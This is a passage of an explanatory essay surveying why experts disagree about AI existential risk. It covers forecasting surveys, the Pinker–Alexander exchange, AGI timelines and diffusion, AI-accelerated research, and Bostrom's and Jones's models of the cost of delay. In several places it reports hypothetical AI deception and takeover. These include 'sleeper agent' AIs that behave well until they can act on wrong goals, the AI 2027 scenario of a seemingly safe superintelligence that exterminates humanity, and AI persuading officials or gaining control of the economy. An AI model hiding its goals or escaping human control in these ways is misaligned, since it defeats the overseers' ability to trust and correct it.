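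The averages for each profession also fit the two outlooks only partly. On a scale where 5 is strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 3.7 on whether drives for self-preservation and control would emerge, compared with 3.4 for both academics and people in industry. On the claim that we can always turn AI off, safety researchers averaged 1.3, while the other two groups were close to 3. If these averages are representative, the experts largely agree about whether AI will develop these drives but disagree about whether people could always shut it down. However, the safety researchers' averages appear to come from just seven people.

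Field thinks the gap in knowledge influences how people assess the risk, and recommends teaching the basic concepts more clearly. But cause and effect could easily be reversed. People often apply for AI safety fellowships, like the one that supplied most of Field's safety researchers, because they are already worried, and learn the vocabulary afterward. A survey taken at a single time would show the same correlation in either case.

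FRI's project is some evidence that studying AI risk doesn't greatly change people's estimates of it. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and learned the other side's arguments well enough to summarise them, but their estimates hardly changed. FRI had recruited them for their scepticism, though, so the same arguments might sway undecided people more. Moderate concern doesn't seem to require much study, since researchers in the 2023 survey who had barely considered the subject gave a median estimate of 5%.

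Each side can accuse the other of ignorance, since Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

### Group culture

People learn what to believe about AI partly from each other. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Pinker complained that those who worry about existential risk from AI overlapped with parts of the effective altruism community and of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason without bias, and that the groups shared a "bad epistemic habit". In a comment reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he described the habit as starting with a few assumptions and building a long abstract argument by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another".

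FRI found signs of group influence on both sides. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their estimates by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly sensible, because people whose judgement you trust have probably learned something if they change their minds. But eleven estimates from people who rely on each other's judgement provide less evidence than eleven independent ones, whether those people are superforecasters or effective altruists. The groups may also differ in personality. The sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, so they may be more conscientious, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Nobody in the project tested either idea.

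Selection helps explain why leaders in AI safety have a median estimate of 25%, but it can't account for all concern about AI. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes this point in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), mainly to answer the accusation that AI companies exaggerate the danger for profit. He cites Grace's 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, who were included because they had presented work at large AI conferences, not because they feared AI. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

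Alexander also points out that the company leaders who now give warnings gave the same ones before they had AI companies, which counts against a financial motive. It fits fairly well with selection, though, because some of the people who now run the industry already had these fears when they entered it. Their fears could still be correct.

### Where the arguments diverge

Whereas FRI recruited people to argue for eight weeks, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in existing interviews. It used AI models to extract guests' conclusions about AI, and their reasons, from 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* released between 2018 and March 2026. DeepSeek and Claude each did every task independently, then GPT-4.1 compared their work with the source and produced the final version.

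The method breaks an argument into premises of five types: claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and value judgements. The models also filled in unstated premises. The models identified 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues then paired the optimistic arguments with the pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 remaining pairs. For those pairs, the models looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

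| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Most of the root disagreements were about what AI will do and why, and a small share were about definitions. The guests discussed facts about the present more than anything else but rarely disagreed over them, which is further evidence against the idea that one side is simply better informed.

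The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and broadly agree about the current state of AI, but they estimate the risk differently. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks people will develop countermeasures, as they have for earlier technologies. For instance, a personal AI assistant could block attempts at manipulation the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks keeping a superintelligence safe forever would be like writing the most complex program in history without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. He also thinks the history of fixing things after they go wrong is no guide, because an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance.

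The most common pessimistic argument, made by twelve guests, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. The most common optimistic argument, made by ten, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Others argued that AI won't have the drives that evolution gave to animals, because it is a designed product. Koçak and colleagues summarize this as a dispute between design and emergence, meaning a dispute over whether the makers of AI can anticipate how it will behave.

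The study covers only one podcast, which favours science and technology, so it is a narrow sample of public debate, and people may not give their real reasons in an interview. Speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, so the AI models had to infer many of the premises that would reveal a clash of values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which is reassuring about the extraction. The thousands of pairs also come from fewer than 200 conclusions, but Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their margins of error, and the main pattern held.

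They conclude that the debate about existential risk is mainly about forecasts and causes and less about values, and they note that FRI's project supports this conclusion. But both studies were about how dangerous AI is, and people with different values can agree on a probability. Values matter more in deciding what to do. Koçak and colleagues also compared the views of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio on jobs. Both men agree that AI will eliminate some jobs, but half of their root disagreements were about values, including whether governments should still act urgently when a change benefits people on average.

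### Pinker, Alexander and the burden of proof

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considered such debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He praised Alexander's integrity but called most of the doom scenarios preposterous, including one in which an AI turns our bodies into paperclips. Alexander replied in October, and Pinker answered at much greater length in November. Much of the exchange is about who has to prove what.

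Pinker's best argument is that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that knowledge of the world has to come from observation and experiment. He thinks people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single scale of power that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to a machine that knows everything. If he is right, an AI couldn't design a perfect weapon just by thinking. It would have to test things, which takes time and might attract attention. People who predict human extinction therefore need to explain how the AI gets past each obstacle.

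In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that the argument for worry doesn't need a theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point AI will surpass humans. Progress will level off eventually, but nobody has a good reason to think it will do so just below human level. Alexander adds that abilities tend to rise together in both animals and AI. For example, the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets.

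The most damaging part of Alexander's letter is about Pinker's past doubts about AI, which Alexander says go back to 2019. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would "improve exponentially". An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Pinker therefore has a poor record of predicting what AI can do, much like the superforecasters in FRI's tournament.

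Alexander is right that people who expect progress to stop at a convenient point should give a reason. But that argument only supports expecting AI that is smarter than humans, which FRI's sceptics mostly expected too. Pinker's demand for evidence has more force on the separate question of whether such an AI would want to kill everyone, and could. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. In it, a superintelligence appears safe, makes the world rich, and then exterminates humanity with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker also notes that Alexander has put the probability of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, which is very high for something that has never happened.

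A long story with many steps does tend to be improbable, but how improbable depends heavily on what someone thinks of each step. Suppose that a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong in turn. Someone who gives each of them an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, will put the total at

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

That happens to be the estimate Alexander gave in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). Someone who gives each step 25% will get about 0.1%, the starting estimate of FRI's sceptics. Both people could be reasonable about every step.

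The calculation also assumes that there is only one route to disaster. *AI 2027* describes one in detail, and a story that detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. In the 2023 essay, Alexander describes others, including one without superweapons, in which people lose control by gradually handing the economy and the military over to AI. Ten independent routes with a 3% chance each would make the total risk about 26%. So the overall danger can be large even if Pinker is right that any particular scenario is far-fetched.

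Deciding what would count as evidence of safety is harder. In the same essay, Alexander worries about AI "sleeper agents", which have the wrong goals but behave well until they have a chance to act on them. If a trustworthy AI and a competent sleeper agent behave the same way, we can't tell from good behaviour which one we have. A sceptic could fairly object that the theory is very hard to refute, since both good and bad behaviour fit it. But not everyone who worries treats it as irrefutable. FRI's concerned group said years without signs of dangerous abilities would reassure them. Alexander thinks people could check some of an untrusted AI's safety work. If it offered a method for reading the internal workings of other AI systems, for example, researchers could try the method on many models.

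The phrase "burden of proof" also mixes up two questions. One is how likely disaster is, and neither side wins that by default. The other side's lack of proof doesn't justify an estimate, whether that estimate is zero or one third. Pinker reasonably objects to the precision of numerical estimates, which he calls "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. But the word "preposterous" also expresses a mood, and unlike a numerical estimate, it can't be scored afterwards.

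The standard of proof for acting should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A court needs strong evidence of guilt before it sends someone to prison, whereas an engineer needs strong evidence that a bridge is safe before letting traffic onto it. Alexander thinks advanced AI is more like the bridge. Pinker accepts that AI has real dangers but thinks talk of doom may be counterproductive, so he sees harm in a false alarm too.

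Pinker and Alexander favor more similar policies than their tone suggests. Robbins notes, in a satirical piece written in the voice of Ayn Rand, that both consider AI dangerous, both want regulation and neither wants a ban. Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for the harm they cause, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. They disagree more about what happens if the technical work goes badly. Pinker is reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, but Alexander expects people to hand over control of those too. He would permanently ban minds smarter than ours if alignment research couldn't keep up.

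## When AI will arrive and how quickly it will spread

Alignment research can keep up with AI only if it has enough time. People discussing how much time there is use the word "timelines" for three different forecasts: when AGI will arrive, how fast AI will improve afterwards, and how fast it will spread through the economy, which is called diffusion. Someone can expect AGI within three years and still think that most workplaces will change slowly for decades.

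### One date, opposite conclusions

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how it is defined. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. But the question defined parity by exam results in maths, physics and computer science, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). A machine could pass those exams and still be unable to do most jobs.

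The speed of improvement after AGI matters because AI could take over the work of improving AI. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, interviewed in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), describes an extreme version of this called the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, better AI makes AI research more efficient, which produces better AI, even if the number of chips stays fixed. Ten years of progress might then take six months, which is twenty times the usual speed. If that pace lasted, AI would make twenty years of progress while a government took a year to pass a law.

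Diffusion could be slow even if the other two were fast. In an early 2025 podcast for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett was only 70–80% sure that a cheap AI system as good as humans at everything would push economic growth above 30% a year.

People who expect AGI at the same time can still disagree about what to do about it. Suppose two officials both expect it in three years. One believes that making it safe will take ten years, so she wants to stop. The other fears that a rival country will build it first, so he wants to go faster. Neither would change their mind if they expected AGI in five years instead. A late date can make a pause seem pointless, but it can also make someone with a serious illness want AI companies to hurry.

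Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano therefore wants a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" makes the best-known case for expecting AI to change the world slowly. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect AI to be important.

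Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a technology and using it. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People and firms then decide whether to adopt the products, and wide adoption may require new laws and kinds of organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, so progress in the laboratory is a poor guide to AI's effects. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and lawyers also need practical skills that are much harder to test.

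"AI as Normal Technology" argues that adoption takes decades. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, because simply installing electric power didn't make a factory much more efficient. The gains came when owners redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis from the health software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Even popular AI tools can be used for very little of people's work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

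Narayanan and Kapoor say that these limits would remain even if AI research became arbitrarily fast, because some knowledge comes only from dealing with the world, such as whether a drug works or how a particular company really operates. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that neither a disappointing new model nor an impressive one should change anyone's mind about their view. This is consistent with their argument, but it means that benchmark results can do little to test it. The best evidence would be how fast organisations change.

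The next premise is that society adapts while this happens. As machines take over some tasks, people move to others, such as specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. Firms also test a system on small decisions before they trust it with large ones, so a system that interpreted its instructions far too literally would fail early. Regulation has ended dangerous races between companies in industries from meatpacking to aviation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media as a less successful case, because its harms are hard to trace to a particular product and regulators were slow to act.

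Other experts doubt that institutions will adapt in time. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that only 5% of the foreign policy experts they surveyed expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. Over 70% thought that a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor call government efforts to prepare for AI's dangers "underwhelming" and say that the United States is bad at ordinary policymaking. Their theory assumes that society will adapt, but they describe it as a prescription as much as a prediction.

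They recommend resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. This includes fixing security flaws in hospitals and power grids, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and protecting whistleblowers. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on models that anyone can download. They argue that too many people already know how to build capable models, that enforcement would have to get harsher as training got cheaper, and that relying on a few companies would leave everyone exposed if one of them failed. They admit that releasing models openly might help people defend themselves against ordinary misuse but would also make a superintelligence harder to contain.

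### What the theory implies about pace

The theory implies that building a more capable model a year sooner does less good than people expect, because most of the benefits come only with adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "we don't have to fret as much about the speed of capability development". They see little reason to race to build AGI, but they would speed up adoption in some places. They call for governments to train workers, open up public data and make it clear who is liable when AI causes harm.

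Delaying a new kind of AI can lose benefits even if it would spread slowly. Suppose that it takes 20 years to spread, with its benefits growing steadily until they reach their full yearly value. If it were invented a year later, the world would lose about half of one year's full benefits over the first decade. If it took only two years to spread, the same delay would lose a whole year's full benefits. The loss would be close to zero only if organisations were so busy absorbing older AI that they wouldn't have used the new kind any sooner.

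Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic interventions based on fear of superintelligence, and say these would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They regard an intervention as more "extraordinary" if it acts on predicted harms instead of demonstrated ones, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal government. A compulsory halt to AI development to prevent an AI takeover would meet at least the first two conditions. However, their detailed arguments are mostly against keeping powerful AI in a few hands, and some of these are weaker against a halt that applied to everyone, since it wouldn't give any company a monopoly on new models. They also don't oppose every delay. They think voluntary testing before release could usefully give defenders more time, and they call export controls on chips a modest measure.

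Narayanan and Kapoor are also less confident in the theory than some of its admirers are. They give no probabilities, leave out military AI, and want governments to be ready to change course. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero.

Slow adoption does not show that AI is safe. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal can start using it immediately, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers needn't wait. Their case on safety rests on separate claims, mainly that people can control AI without first solving alignment and that defenders can keep up with attackers. The journalist Derek Thompson is therefore consistent in accepting their economics but not their view of the risks.

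### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, with profound effects soon afterwards. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users of AI, when the boldest ones determine how quickly it spreads. While hospitals were struggling with sepsis software, 76% of doctors in one study were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their employers' involvement. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

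These figures fit both theories better than either side suggests. A doctor can paste a treatment plan into a chatbot in a minute, but electricity's large gains came from rebuilding factories, and rebuilding a hospital takes much longer. Rapid personal use is therefore weak evidence that the economy will change quickly, but stronger evidence against the idea that safety worries will keep AI out of important decisions for decades.

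The AI Futures Project's more important reply is that only the AI companies themselves, the government and the military have to adopt AI for it to matter. AI companies are skilled at using AI and face little regulation, so they can use a new model for research almost immediately. If that research leads to superintelligence, it could do so while most of the economy is still learning to use the previous year's products. The superintelligence could then help overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

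The two sides also disagree about whether the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because developers couldn't safely let them learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from how much data AI needs, and future AI could need less. This reply is convincing for driving but less so for drug trials, where even a perfect learner may have to wait years to find out whether a treatment has late side effects.

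Narayanan and Kapoor think the reply mostly doesn't address their argument. They don't expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because an AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design.

### What both camps accepted

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything they can, but faster and more cheaply.

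| Both camps accept | They still disagree about |
|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives | Whether companies could build strong AGI in a laboratory, without years of feedback from the real world |
| Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Whether it is likely that soon |
| AI will soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks | How much that reveals about real jobs |
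| Alignment is unsolved and shouldn't be the last line of defence | Whether other controls would work on superhuman AI |
| A secret burst of rapid self-improvement would be dangerous | Whether self-improvement would cause an explosion or run into bottlenecks |

They also agreed that AI shouldn't control critical systems, that developers should be open about safety and submit to independent audits, and that the spread of AI products is generally good. The statement contains no agreement on whether to slow AI down.

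Narayanan and Kapoor often say that their forecast of slow effects doesn't depend on AI's abilities levelling off. Yet they accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within ten years. These positions are compatible only because they believe that faster laboratory research alone can't produce strong AGI. So their theory does depend on when AI arrives, at least for AI that meets this very demanding standard. In a passage that Asterisk reprints, they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one.

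Pessimists and optimists both predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Less than a year after they made this prediction, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The prediction may still hold if it covers only laboratory science, but it was clearly too cautious about research that needs no laboratory, such as mathematics.

### Cal Newport: no superintelligence, but real harm

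The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that superintelligence is coming, but he wants someone to restrain the companies that are trying to build it. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is even possible. He also argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning the race to build it will care less about the damage they do on the way. His main example is a set of hacking attacks on the AI company Hugging Face in summer 2026. By his account, OpenAI gave its AI agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran them with poor safeguards because it wanted to do well on a hacking test.

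Newport favours intervention against OpenAI and Anthropic because of how they behave now, so his argument would hold whether superintelligence was five years away or impossible. He does not want to end AI research, and points out that AI systems for driving cars and studying proteins have little to do with the large language models those companies build.

Newport's confidence about superintelligence has less support. He says that many key innovations are still missing and dismisses self-improving AI as an idea that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. But the idea's age isn't evidence against it, and by 2026 AI companies had data on how much their own models were speeding up research.

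### AI research in 2026

The AI Futures Project expects AI adoption to matter most inside AI companies, where it has been very fast. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) collects several measurements. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Over a single summer, the OpenAI researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 worth a day.

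That is far less than the 40 years factories needed. But an AI company's staff are probably the keenest and most expert AI users, so their speed isn't a good guide to everyone else's. Doubling the rate of progress is also far less than multiplying it by twenty.

Whether the acceleration continues depends partly on whether AI can decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent did the programming for every model. The study compared the models with the best attempt on each problem by a group of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning its experiments needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. The margin of error was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end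 is above human level. Each run also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

The trend is harder to interpret. This kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, so new models need far fewer experiments to get a good result. But the final scores that models reach have kept improving at the old rate, doubling about every 14.6 months. The three-month figure matters more, and an explosion looks more likely, if AI research is held back by a shortage of computing for experiments, but the slower figure is the better guide if really good ideas are what's scarce.

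*TasteVal* also gave the models their problems, so it didn't test whether they could choose good ones. Two other tests suggest that models are worse at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models got the broad directions right but did much worse on specific approaches. Both tests score models on how well they match human choices, though, so a model with better ideas than ours would also lose marks.

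Outside the AI companies, the evidence from earlier in 2026 favoured Narayanan and Kapoor. Their essay on government intervention cites Thompson's summary of the American economy: average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. These figures count against rapid diffusion but not against an early date for superintelligence, because AI research can speed up dramatically in such an economy.

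### Patel and Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Ege Erdil have both moved their forecasts earlier, but they still disagree by about a decade. The table also includes Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and has moved his forecast both earlier and later.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 (median) |
| | November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 (median) |
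| | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Patel | Early 2026 | Superintelligence | At least the better part of a decade away |
| | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2023 | AI able to do any remote job | About 40 years away |
| | Early 2025 | AI able to do any remote job | About 30 years away |
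| | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

Patel changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 they were solving problems that leading mathematicians had worked on for decades. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has mostly automated proof, and that there is little evidence it can come up with deep questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters much less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a proof is valuable partly for the theory it leads to. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training method produces a better model. So a model that can work nonstop, draw on a wide range of research and solve well-defined problems might speed up AI research enormously, even if it never produces a profound idea.

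This comparison is weakest on how results are checked. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply, but the only sure way to find out whether a method works for the largest models is to train one, which takes a lot of time and money. Patel also concedes that current models learn poorly on the job and that this limits their usefulness. He discusses this problem in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

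In early 2025 Erdil thought that AI's skill at mathematics had almost nothing to do with its economic effects, because mathematicians are a tiny part of the economy and scientific progress has many other bottlenecks. Most jobs depend on abilities so common that we hardly notice them, such as adapting a plan when something goes wrong. Those abilities probably evolved over a much longer period than the ability to do algebra, so they may be harder to reproduce. Erdil paid more attention to the revenue of AI companies, which had grown faster than he predicted. Patel treats mathematics as a preview of AI research, while Erdil was asking what it showed about the rest of the economy, so they don't really disagree about mathematics.

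Erdil and Kokotajlo do disagree about how likely a software-only singularity is. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance within three years and says the evidence doesn't justify more. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. In the podcast with Erdil, Barnett asked why someone whose forecast kept getting earlier shouldn't "update all the way" to a much earlier date. Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his forecast often enough to suspect a bias. He has since moved it about 15 years earlier, which makes Barnett's question harder to dismiss. However, Kokotajlo moved his own forecast later by two years during 2025, so new evidence hasn't always led to earlier forecasts.

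Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, while Kokotajlo thinks that people will probably lose control of AI unless companies slow down substantially. Their different forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of this disagreement. According to Patel, both men agree that their probabilities aren't hugely different and that the world needs a plan even on Erdil's estimate of a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. They also disagree about whether powerful AI would treat people well, which a later arrival wouldn't settle.

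### How expected harms change with speed

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Faster progress also raised the panel's other forecasts, though less steeply.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the risk, from any cause, of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people this century | About 30% | About 67% |
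| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts expected reported cybercrime losses, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, to more than double even if AI progressed slowly. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian. With no assumption about AI progress, the median expert expected that number to stay about the same until 2040. With rapid progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that it would rise by at least two.

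Both the optimists and the pessimists on the panel said that faster progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. On this point they agree with Narayanan and Kapoor, who also treat adaptation as a real protection. The panelists disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

The forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 are the most useful for deciding how fast to build AI. Even if progress is slow until 2030, there would still be 70 years to develop the same AI. If the danger depended only on how capable AI eventually became, the two forecasts should be fairly close, but they are 2% with slow progress and 10% with faster progress. Perhaps the experts think the extra time makes AI safer. Or they may think slow progress before 2030 would be a sign that very powerful AI is much further off than it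 seems, or not coming at all. Only the first explanation supports deliberately slowing AI down, because doing so would give people more time without changing how hard AI is to build.

These forecasts don't cover AI's benefits, which the institute left for its next survey. Someone could therefore accept every forecast and still want rapid progress if they expected it to save enough lives.

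## What delay costs: lives, health and economic growth

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 62 million more deaths. Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people alive today could therefore have good reason to accept even a high chance of extinction. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom describes the paper as a shock because Bostrom had long been a leading advocate of reducing existential risk.

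Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and those chances add up. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds it will bring many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks this fits better than the comparison to Russian roulette sometimes made by writers who want to stop AI development, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since all of us will die within a few decades.

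The analogy fits individuals better than it fits humanity. Everyone alive today will die unless medicine improves enormously, but humanity could survive for a very long time because people have children. Bostrom deliberately takes a person-affecting view here, which counts only the interests of existing people, and leaves future generations for other work.

### Build now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, or about 0.07%. At that constant risk, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

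If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Even someone who thought the launch had a 95% chance of killing everyone would expect to live longer by going ahead, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years averages 70 years. Bostrom also multiplies the years after a successful launch by how good they are compared with years now, so the highest acceptable risk rises further if life after the launch is better.

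| Average years left after a successful launch | Life is as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The bottom row shows the highest acceptable risk if superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because it cures many diseases but can't stop ageing. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he picked the figure "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point. The exact number matters less than whether superintelligence would stop ageing, because 400 years would still give a limit of 90%.

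The test also values a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many people don't, so Bostrom considers someone who values each year 3% less than the one before. To that person, the 40 years are worth about 18 undiscounted years and the 1,400 years only about 33, so the limit falls from 97% to 44%. People also tend to dislike gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. If the value of a life rises only with the square root of its length, a stronger aversion to risk than Bostrom assumes, the limit is 83% without the 3% discount and 25% with it.

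The 97% figure is therefore fragile, but the conclusion that launching beats never launching is much less so. A limit of 25% is still far above the 5% that AI researchers typically gave in the 2023 survey, and it equals the median among AI safety leaders. Most people in this debate would favor launching over never launching if they shared Bostrom's moral view and his expectations about medicine.

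The test considers only the risk of extinction, which is narrower than most people's P(doom). In the conclusion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that the tolerable chance of building a *misaligned* superintelligence might be as high as 100%, because such an AI wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. Some readers objected that it might do something worse than that. A person who fears permanent enslavement would have to give some outcomes a value below zero, which could greatly lower the tolerable risk.

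### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) starts with economic growth rather than health. He asks when people should stop using AI if it raises consumption but could cause human extinction. In his model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, but each year of use carries a probability δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

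Let u(c) be the value of living for a year at consumption c, with death worth zero, and let u′(c) be the value of one more dollar. Another year of AI raises consumption by g × c, which is worth g × c × u′(c). It also brings a probability δ of losing u(c). People should continue as long as the gain is larger than the expected loss, and stop when the two are equal:

g × c × u′(c) = δ × u(c)

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

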